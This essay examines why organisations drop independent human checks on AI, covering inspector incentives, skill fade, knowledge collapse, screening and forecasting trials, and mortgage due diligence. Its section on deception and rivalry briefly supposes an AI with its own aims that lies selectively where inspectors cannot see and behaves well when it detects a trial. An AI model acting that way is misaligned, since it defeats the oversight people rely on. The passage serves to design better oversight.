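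A common supplier makes it even harder for firms to learn from each other's failures. If 20 firms use AIs that fail independently, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will fail within ten years and give the others a warning. If all 20 use the same AI, so that any failure hits them all at once, there is a 90 per cent chance that the decade passes without a warning. Otherwise, the first warning is a disaster at all 20 firms.

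Managers can have even less reason than their firms to worry about rare failures. Before the financial crisis, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described this problem among investment managers in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). Clients judge managers against their peers, so managers have an incentive to take risks that clients can't see. Rajan explained that the easiest to hide are tail risks, which pay generously most of the time but very occasionally cause severe losses. He was also concerned that financial firms could expose themselves to unlikely dangers that their collective behaviour made more likely.

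Dropping a second source has the same pattern of gains and losses as the investments Rajan wrote about. A manager who drops the inspectors, who cost $1.2 million a year and are worth $2 million, can report an extra $1.2 million of profit every year. The chance of a failure they would have caught is only 0.4 per cent a year, so a manager who stays for five years has a 98 per cent chance of leaving before the decision does any damage.

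Rajan also pointed out that managers have an incentive to herd, because someone who makes the same choices as everyone else can't do much worse than they do. The only manager in an industry who still pays for inspectors looks extravagant in a normal year, while a manager who dropped them when everyone else did will have made the same mistake as many others if the AI fails.

### Paying people to stay alert

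The cost of the inspectors, treated as fixed so far, may rise as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have found that the rarer an AI's errors are, the more an organisation must pay people to keep looking for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox (summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version. The AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer can see whether an answer is right but not how hard the worker tried. If it pays a reward of R for each right answer, a little more effort raises the worker's expected reward by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error. The worker will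 make that effort only if the gain covers its cost, c′(e). The employer therefore needs to pay

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e))

which grows in proportion to 1/p.

Suppose a careful check takes effort the worker values at $5 and always finds any error. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the worker will check only if the reward for a correct report is at least $50. At 1 per cent the figure is $500, and at 0.1 per cent it is $5,000. The employer also has to pay this reward on nearly every report, because nearly all of them were right before the check.

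More general payment rules can reduce the cost but not eliminate the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment must grow without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero. Under the more general rules, though, the minimum payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/p when workers are indifferent to risk. If the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

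The result also assumes that payments can't be negative. If an employer could fine a worker $5,000 for each missed error, an ordinary wage would be enough to make checking worthwhile even at 0.1 per cent. Few employees could pay such a fine, but an engineer who might lose a licence faces a similar penalty.

The paradox also applies to inspectors who can see the AI's figures, because copying those figures is the easiest way to be right. The organisation may then keep paying for inspections that no longer check the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result by Lu and Tomlin, in which giving managers an AI's demand forecast can reduce the effort they put into their own forecasts.

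According to Wharton, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. A firm that uses worse AI than its rivals will lose out to them, so competition favours relying on the AI alone.

Yin and colleagues propose a way to control the cost. The employer inserts wrong AI answers into a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The worker's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If the employer plants errors in 5 per cent of reports, a $100 bonus justifies $5 of effort on each report, and the expected cost stays at $5 a report however accurate the AI becomes.

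This is a good answer to the paradox as Bastani and Cachon posed it, but it works only if workers can't recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest using the AI's real past mistakes, though a new kind of fault may not resemble any of them.

The scheme also doesn't give the employer a reason to pay the $5. A check that catches every error is worth the AI's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. When the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a $5 check is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than $500. At 0.1 per cent, an error would have to cost more than $5,000. Planting errors makes attentive checking affordable, but the employer still has less reason to pay for it as the AI improves.

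### Skills that the AI rarely calls on

An alert inspector also has to know what to look for, and people lose skills that they don't use. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the job alone. The firm decides how far to involve a worker in the meantime, on a scale from 0 to 1. Involving the worker lowers output today, because the AI would have done better, but it provides practice. The worker's skill stays constant when involvement equals

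γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill fades, and φ is how fast the worker learns.

Singh and colleagues illustrate their model with γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. A worker then needs an involvement of 0.57 to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time, 0.86 if it fails 10 per cent of the time, and 0.98 if it fails 1 per cent of the time. Workers get some of their practice from the AI's failures, so a more reliable AI leaves them with less. A more capable AI also means that the firm gives up better work each time it lets a person practise by doing the job.

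The firm also has less reason to pay for practice. If workers can't move to another employer, it values their skill only as a fallback, and it wants less of a fallback if it expects fewer failures. With the same illustrative values, a firm whose AI fails 45 per cent of the time today will stop involving workers altogether if it expects the rate to fall below about 10 per cent in the next period. These values are hypothetical, so 10 per cent is not a prediction, but the model shows how workers can need more practice while the firm will pay for less.

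Two of the model's assumptions matter for second sources. The first is that workers learn best when the AI usually works but sometimes fails, so the model leaves out training that doesn't depend on real failures, such as practice on simulated ones. The second is that the AI fails openly, and everybody knows that a person must take over. A firm whose AI fails without anyone noticing may underestimate how much it needs skilled people.

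Competition for workers can also lead firms to keep them involved. Singh and colleagues add a second firm that pays the same wages and competes for the same workers. Workers prefer a job that builds their skills, because skills raise their future pay, so a firm may keep them involved to attract them. A more capable AI can strengthen this motive, because workers can learn more from it. However, Singh and colleagues prove that if workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches, firms involve them less than a single employer would. This is because workers who leave take their skills with them, and the firm that trained them loses its investment.

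If workers respond strongly, firms may involve them more but give most of the practice to workers who are already highly skilled. A bank might therefore keep its best analysts in practice because they could leave for another bank, but a dam inspector with only one possible employer lacks that leverage.

The supply of skilled people could also run out before an organisation decides to drop the channel. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill when they expect AI to replace it. A student who thinks AI will be inspecting bridges in ten years may choose another career, even if human bridge inspectors turn out to be worth keeping.

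### Living off shared knowledge

Each organisation has another reason to economise on a second source, which is that part of the benefit goes to other organisations. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how this could go wrong. When people work on a problem, they learn about the case in front of them and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, an engineer who examines a cracked bridge learns whether that bridge is safe and adds to what the profession knows about cracks.

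If an AI can assess whether a bridge is safe, an engineer has less reason to inspect it, and the inspection's contribution to general knowledge is lost. An organisation loses very little by stopping on its own. If 100 agencies contribute equally, one that stops saves the whole cost of its inspections, while the shared supply of new knowledge falls by only 1%. But if they all stop, everyone's decisions eventually suffer, because people need general knowledge to use advice about a particular case, and the AI also depends on knowledge that people have produced.

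Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can end in "knowledge collapse", where general knowledge eventually disappears even though the AI still gives high-quality advice on individual cases. That happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves and the AI's advice is accurate enough. At lower levels of accuracy, a society may end up with either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. As accuracy rises, collapse becomes possible from more starting points, and past a threshold it is the only outcome. Society can therefore be better off with less accurate advice, and Acemoglu and colleagues work out how a regulator could deliberately reduce the accuracy. Better ways of pooling human knowledge, unlike more accurate AI, always make society better off.

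The decline could be hard to notice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) includes a simplified model in which a fixed share of knowledge goes out of date each year and human effort replaces it. Suppose that share is 10 per cent and people suddenly halve their effort. Knowledge will eventually fall by half, but after five years it will still be about 80 per cent of its original level. This calculation leaves out any further loss of effort as knowledge declines.

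Kallel and El Louadi take the danger seriously but don't think the model shows that collapse is likely. Their most important criticism is that the model's prediction depends on how strongly people's effort responds to better AI, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate. Professional norms, curiosity or legal duties might keep people working on problems that an AI could solve for them. They also question the sharp division between general and specific knowledge and the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. They note that earlier technologies provoked similar alarms, and consider it politically infeasible to make AI deliberately inaccurate.

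The evidence for the model is mixed. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions somewhere private. People might also use the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and share what they learn, in which case the mechanism could fail altogether.

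Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated the objection that AI can produce general knowledge. When they extend their model so that AI generates its own data, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the same pressures remain unless those data are a perfect substitute for human effort. How well they substitute probably depends on the subject. An AI can produce new mathematics without observing anything, but it can't work out the present condition of a bridge from old reports. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, make a similar point about societies, which change unpredictably and so need a constant supply of new facts.

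Many organisations use the news as a free second source. News is a public good, because readers pass on what they learn to people who never paid for it. Newspapers have covered their costs by selling advertisers their readers' attention, and an AI that summarises their articles takes some of those readers away.

In the version of the model where all news is true, the amount of new reporting is

(share of reading time spent with the producers × value of news ÷ cost of news) raised to the power 1/(ε − σ)

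where ε measures how steeply costs rise with output and σ measures how much more time people spend reading when there is more news. If ε is 2 and σ is 0.5, for example, halving the time that readers spend with producers cuts reporting by 37 per cent, provided that the value and cost of news don't change. An insurer that closes its regional offices because it can always read the local press may be relying on a source that is itself in decline.

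Pooling many local sources into one system can also be harmful. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AIs that learn from people's beliefs and then influence those beliefs. In this model, replacing specialised local systems with a single global one makes people less accurate about at least one subject.

### When scarcity protects a source

Information can become more valuable when it is scarce, which should encourage somebody to keep collecting it. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, a news producer earns more from each additional report when other producers publish less. They also cite field evidence that concern about AI-generated misinformation reduces trust in news overall but increases demand for the most trusted outlets.

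The classic version of this argument concerns financial markets. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from collecting it, so nobody would, and prices could then no longer reflect it. Some investors must therefore keep paying for research, up to the point where the profit just covers the cost.

Suppose that investors rely increasingly on the same AI, and that firms can earn a total of $12 million a year by employing people on the ground to find its mistakes. These firms share the $12 million equally, and each spends $3 million a year on these people. At most four firms can then cover their costs. If two of them stop, the remaining two earn $6 million each, twice what they spend, so other firms have a reason to start again. Competition therefore reduces the number of independent sources but doesn't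 eliminate them.

This protects a source only if its owner can profit from the information before other people have it. An investor who learns that a mine has flooded can sell the mining company's shares, but has no general duty to warn people who live near the mine. A flood agency that learns that a dam is cracking can't profit by betting against its own AI, and shouldn't be allowed to.

The AI must also make mistakes fairly often. If the failures a fund could profit from happened only once a century, and its analysts noticed 40 per cent of them, the fund would have to make $750 million from each one they noticed to cover a cost of $3 million a year. Its clients would probably have to accept decades of losses first, while rival funds without analysts did better. Most clients would leave, as we would expect from Rajan's argument.

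Even where the incentive works, investors may spend on the wrong thing. They profit from knowing something first, so they may buy faster access to the same data the AI uses. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that society can spend too much on information whose only benefit is that somebody gets it early.

### Firms that want to stay in control

Firms that can't trade on information still have reasons to avoid failure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that businesses will generally want to keep control of AI because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. This corrects accounts in which firms hand everything over to AI as soon as a rival does.

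The argument is strongest for frequent mistakes. Suppose a firm's AI makes ten ordinary errors a year, each costing the firm $1 million unless somebody catches it, and the inspectors catch 40 per cent of them. The inspectors then save the firm $4 million a year, which brings their value to $6 million when added to the $2 million from detecting rare disasters. The firm will pay $3 million for them even if it cares nothing about outsiders.

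Now suppose the AI improves and makes only one ordinary error a year, while the chance of a disaster stays the same. The inspectors then save the firm $400,000 on ordinary errors and $2.4 million in total, so it drops them. It had kept their protection against disaster only because they also saved enough on ordinary errors. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may therefore describe firms well while AI makes frequent mistakes, but become less reassuring as AI improves. The argument would be stronger if disasters became rarer at the same rate as ordinary errors, or if firms had to pay for more of the harm they cause.

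### States that fear falling behind

A state bears more of its own losses than a firm does. If the families below the dam are its citizens, the state should count the whole $1.5 billion, which makes the inspectors worth $6 million a year, well above their cost. A state also has no customers who will leave for a cheaper rival next month.

Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to be at a disadvantage against states that give more power to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of a rival can make officials accept enormous risks. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in a race to build superintelligence might tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of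 it. Officials may also use fear of a rival to justify dropping a second source, which is a much smaller risk.

Suppose two rival states each have a second source that is worth $3 million a year more than it costs but slows their decisions. If only one state drops its second source, that state gains a lead worth $5 million a year at the other's expense. If both do, neither has a lead. The table shows the annual gain or loss to one of the states, in millions of dollars.

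| | Rival keeps its source | Rival drops its source |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its source | +3 | −2 |
| State drops its source | +5 | 0 |

Each state does better by dropping its source whatever the other does, so both drop theirs and get nothing, when keeping them would have earned each $3 million. The result depends on the value of speed, and both would keep their sources if the lead were worth less than $3 million. A weather service loses almost nothing to a foreign rival by spending an extra hour on a seasonal forecast, but an air-defence command that waits an hour may lose a war. Officials who can't tell how fast a rival has become may also overestimate what they would lose by waiting.

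Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep people in military command. They favour explicit human approval of the most serious or escalatory attacks, so that a small AI error can't turn into a "flash war" before anyone intervenes. They also recognise that people can end up approving by reflex. The approver would be a much better safeguard with a report that didn't come from the AI, but getting one takes time.

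They are more optimistic about forecasting, where they expect AI to be cheaper and perhaps more accurate than people. They think trust can increase when AIs from different organisations make similar forecasts. But Spiro found that models from different companies tend to share errors, so a state that replaced its human forecasters with several AIs could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

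States don't bear all of their losses either. If a false warning leads one country to attack another, many of the dead will be foreigners. The officials who decide whether to keep a source also have their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their users can control them, don't form independent power bases or challenge authority as human officials sometimes do. A minister may be glad to replace inspectors with AI if their reports have been embarrassing, even if no rival country has done the same.

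## What experiments and trials show about keeping people beside better AI

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people perform alongside AI. Most showed people the AI's answer before asking for their own, which tests how well people supervise the AI. People act as a second source only if they reach a judgement before they see the AI's, and the evidence for keeping them is noticeably better when they do.

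### When people see the AI's answer first

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of the older evidence. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations so that experiments that score different things can be compared. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone.

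For an organisation whose AI is already better than its staff, a narrower result in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) matters more. Teams of people and AI scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone where the people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone where the AI was better. In the second case, if scores follow a bell curve, about 70 per cent of the AI's own results were better than the average team's.

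Most of those AI systems predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The pattern hardly changed. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight unusual ones. The comparison is also slightly biased against the teams, because luck tends to inflate the better of two noisy scores. If a person and an AI were equally good and an experiment scored each of them 50 times, luck alone would make an equally good team look about 0.08 worse than the better scorer. That explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

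A person who works with a better AI makes its results worse on average. This is a good argument against many approval steps but a much weaker one against second sources, because *AutoAnalysis* included only experiments in which a person and an AI worked together on a task. In this field, the AI usually advises and the person decides.

Seeing an AI's advice changes people's judgments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when what they took to be an AI made wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists resisted better but still did badly. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and chose worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People also discount the AI when it is right. Supervisors like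 these are of little use for detecting AI errors, because their own accuracy collapses when the AI fails.

In one result in *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that separation helps. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in several ways.

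### When people judge first

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple procedure in which a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

This procedure overrules the AI only when both people contradict it, which makes it easy to work out when the people help. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability m, and that all their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

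p² + 2pm(1 − p)

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy whenever

m / (1 − m) < (p / (1 − p))²

Two people who agree should overrule the AI only when its odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. People who are right 80 per cent of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so two of them who agree should overrule the AI until its odds reach 16 to 1, or an accuracy of about 94 per cent.

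If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, two such people correct 64 per cent of its errors and spoil 4 per cent of its right answers, which raises accuracy to 92.8 per cent. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, they still correct 64 per cent of its errors, but so many of its answers are now right that they spoil more than they correct, and accuracy falls to 95.7 per cent. Their votes no longer improve accuracy, but they are just as able to notice a failure as before. An organisation in this position should treat their joint disagreement with the AI as a reason to investigate, rather than let them outvote it. The AI would be wrong in about one in seven of these cases.

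Berger and colleagues show that the procedure can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people when people's decisions, and therefore their errors, closely track the AI's. They note some encouraging evidence that people's decisions correlate more with one another's than with a machine's. If so, replacing one person in a panel with an AI makes the panel more varied.

They also applied the procedure to existing data on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote of three people and cut the cost of deciding by 28 to 44 per cent. These are good reasons to add an AI to a panel of people. The case for adding people to an excellent AI depends on the inequality above, which can stop holding as the AI improves.

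### Breast screening with fewer second readings

Breast screening provides the best test of dropping a duplicate human check. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI took over much of the second reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's main result in January 2026.

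Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the AI's findings.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
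| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and they narrowly could. Even an 18 per cent increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI.

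This trial provides the strongest evidence that an organisation can safely drop a duplicate human check. It was large and randomised, and it could measure errors independently of the AI and the radiologists, because a cancer that everyone overlooks usually causes symptoms eventually. An intelligence agency cannot rely on a similar measure because it may never find out what it overlooked.

The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have been detected after the two years, and some might never have done harm. In an earlier analysis of the trial, the AI group had 68 cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules and the other group had 45, with high-grade cases making up about half of the difference. This does not weaken the finding on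 safety, which depends on the cancers that screening missed.

In MASAI, however, at least one radiologist still read every scan with the AI's findings to hand, so the trial tested human supervision of the AI. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. The second radiologist was never a complete second channel either, because both readers worked from the same images. A badly positioned breast or a faulty X-ray machine could mislead them both.

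In a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists judged scans without seeing the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. A scan that the AI rated as risky enough went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Adding a radiologist who judged separately therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 6 per cent compared with the AI alone. The margins of error allow for a much smaller gain, and a radiologist may add less to newer software.

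*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the effect of AI on screening across these trials, but advises against using the average because the trials tested different things. The third trial in the average, in South Korea, tested whether AI helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone. Radiologists found 13.8 per cent more cancers with AI, but this result doesn't show whether to keep a second person.

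### Faults too rare for MASAI to find

Measuring even ordinary outcomes takes very large trials, and rare faults are far harder to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that when MASAI's researchers analysed the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Suppose the software missed every cancer in women with a feature that one woman in a thousand has. The AI group would have included about 53 such women. At roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the expected number of cancers among them would be less than one, so the trial would probably not reveal the fault. A programme that screened a million women would miss about eight cancers this way, scattered among thousands of other cancers.

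A fault from a bad software update is worse because it affects everyone at once. If such a fault had a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, as in the earlier example of the AI and the inspectors, it would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of occurring during the 20 months in which MASAI enrolled women. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual chance is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 years without a failure. Three hundred hospitals could provide 300 years of data in one year, but not if they all used the same software.

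A health service might reasonably accept this risk. Radiologists have blind spots too, and the money saved on second readings could pay for other care. The service could also guard against a sudden fault for much less than it costs to read every scan twice. For example, a radiologist could read a small random sample of scans without the AI, and the service could compare the results each week.

### Professional forecasters and bots

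Forecasting websites such as Metaculus can compare people and AI on questions that neither has seen answered. Metaculus runs a tournament for AI bots and gives some of the same questions to professional forecasters. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer gap is too small, compared with the variation between questions, to give any real evidence of who is better. Professionals took the top four individual places in the summer, down from the top nine in the spring.

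Other comparisons put AI level with human forecasters or ahead of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These contests include questions on politics and geopolitics, so the results make it harder to maintain, as the review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* does, that AI is weaker than people in complex or uncertain fields with little data.

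Professionals who are only as accurate as the bots can still improve a combined forecast. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts cuts the error variance by (1 − r)/2. At the two correlations between people and AI that Byun and Wilder measured, averaging would cut the variance by 2 per cent (at 0.963) or 39 per cent (at 0.216), so the benefit depends heavily on whether people and bots make errors on the same questions.

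The results of Metaculus's spring tournament suggest that the professionals and the bots often have different weaknesses. The professionals outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, yet the teams finished almost level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus's account of the tournament gives no score for a combined team, though Metaculus could calculate one from the forecasts it already holds.

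*AIA Forecaster* (2025) comes closest to the missing test. Its AI system was less accurate than the consensus on prediction markets, where people bet on events, but combining the AI's forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market alone. This supports the idea that a weaker source can improve a better one, but here the AI was the weaker source. The market also isn't purely human. FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasters, bets real money wherever its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and each bet moves the price a little towards that forecast.

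Showing forecasters a good estimate first makes it hard for them to improve on it. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on its market questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it.

Forecasters who judge separately from the bots still get most of their information from the same news, so a false story that every newspaper repeats could mislead both. An agency looking for a second source might do better with a mediocre forecaster who knows people in the relevant ministry than with an excellent one who reads the same articles as the AI.

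### Using a second AI instead

A professional forecaster costs far more than another bot, so an organisation may prefer to check its AI with a second one. But Kim and colleagues and Spiro found evidence that models share mistakes, which makes a second model less useful as a check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models' answers tends to favour models that resemble it, which makes it a less reliable auditor.

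Adding a less accurate person to an AI can reduce error more than adding a second AI, because the two AIs' errors are more similar. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 between models. At that correlation, by the weighting formula for averaging two sources, adding a second AI as accurate as the first cuts the error variance by about 12 per cent. Adding a person whose errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI's, but have a correlation of only 0.2 with them, cuts it by about 18 per cent. With the same 0.2 correlation, the person would remain at least as useful as the second AI until their errors were about 1.8 times as large as the first AI's.

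The person does respectably, but if the second AI costs a hundredth as much, most organisations will take the 12 per cent. As both AIs improve, the person falls past 1.8 times and the second AI becomes the better choice on accuracy too.

The Metaculus bots show a similar limit. In the spring, the best single bot scored 4.51 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the smaller teams. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind because the many weak bots diluted the few good ones. Metaculus cautions that the differences among the small teams are mostly noise. Still, a second or third good AI probably helps, but a large crowd of AIs doesn't. The maker of the bot that finished eleventh in the spring deliberately included a model whose forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

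*AutoAnalysis* also serves as a small trial of one AI checking another, because AI agents did nearly all the work of the review. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the figures, and an Anthropic model then rechecked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of those based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and its checks turned up no errors in means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

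Vaccaro and colleagues rightly caution that models from different companies may make similar errors. They also checked samples by hand, but the samples were small and the checkers were not independent. The disagreements over full papers are the most instructive, because they all arose where the second AI couldn't get hold of the paper. The two AIs had seen different parts of the evidence, and a more intelligent second AI still wouldn't have known what was in a paper it couldn't open.

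### Doctors who are used to AI

The studies above measure what people can do now, but a person who works beside an AI for years may get worse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can help by marking possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) recounts a study of how often doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after they had become used to working with it. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without AI.

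In one respect, this study is a better test of a second source than most experiments on people and AI, because it measures what the doctors found without AI. Its weakness is that it compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and other things may have changed between those periods. For example, once doctors could choose when to use AI, they may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest even if the doctors' skills had not declined. A busier schedule could also have lowered the rate.

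Critics have disputed the claim that AI caused the fall, and the paper now carries a published correction. Bauer treats the result as one piece of evidence among several and does not rely on it to establish the cause. That seems right, since the result fits Singh and colleagues' model of fading skills but would also fit several more ordinary explanations. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it.

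The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the effect is real and inspectors suffered the same loss, their chance of noticing an AI's failure would fall from 40 to about 32 per cent. In the earlier example, their detection value would fall from $2 million a year to about $1.6 million, which is still more than the $1.2 million they cost. A second loss of a fifth would reduce it to about $1.3 million, barely enough to justify keeping them, and the study doesn't show whether the decline stops.

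### Deception and rivalry

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI's ordinary mistakes because these are common. Serious failures are too rare to allow a precise measurement. At the 1 per cent annual risk used earlier, a ten-year study of 100 organisations would include only about ten. If inspectors noticed four of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, a range too wide to show whether the inspectors were worth their cost.

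Researchers can get more cases to study by planting errors, as the mammography experiment did with its wrong suggestions. But deliberate deception differs from both ordinary mistakes and randomly planted ones, because a deceiver chooses where to lie. Suppose that half of all possible false reports concern buildings an inspector passes on the road, and the inspector notices 80 per cent of those and none of the others. In a trial with randomly planted errors, the inspector would notice 40 per cent. An intruder who knew the route would lie only about the other buildings, and the inspector would notice none of those lies.

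An AI system with aims of its own could do the same, and could also behave perfectly whenever it recognised that it was in a trial. A trial would be more realistic if a hostile team chose the errors. None of the large studies of screening or forecasting did this, which was reasonable because the difficult cases in those fields aren't chosen to deceive the observer.

The studies also leave out competition. Metaculus uses its professional forecasters as a benchmark, so it has a reason to keep them however good the bots become, and a Swedish screening programme doesn't lose patients to a cheaper one in Norway. A private clinic can lose patients to a cheaper rival. If it kept two radiologists on every scan, it would now pay for almost 80 per cent more readings than a rival that worked as the AI group in MASAI did, and it could not cite any trial showing that its patients were safer.

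## What happened to duplicate checks in finance

Financial firms competing with one another have dropped some second sources, weakened others and kept others. The screening and forecasting studies left out this competitive pressure. In most of these cases, the alternative to people was a credit score, a statistical model or an electronic market, not modern AI. But people were slower and more expensive than the alternative, as they are now, and investigators have since pieced together much of what happened.

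### Rereading mortgages before 2008

Before the financial crisis, American lenders often sold their mortgages to banks, which bundled thousands of them into securities and sold these to investors. Simkovic (2013) explains in *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization* that lenders generally knew the most about whether borrowers would repay, but investors bore much of the loss if borrowers defaulted.

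A bank's main source of information about the loans was an electronic file from the lender. Its second source was a company that reread the paperwork, the largest being Clayton Holdings. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), given by a Clayton executive to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes the process. The bank chose a sample of the loans it was considering buying. Clayton's underwriters compared the electronic data with the documents, recalculated the borrower's income where they could, and graded each loan. A loan got a 1 if it met the lender's guidelines and any extra standards the bank had set, a 2 if it fell short but had a compensating strength, such as a borrower with large savings, and a 3 if it fell short without one. The lender could then supply missing documents, and the bank could overrule Clayton and "waive in" a loan graded 3.

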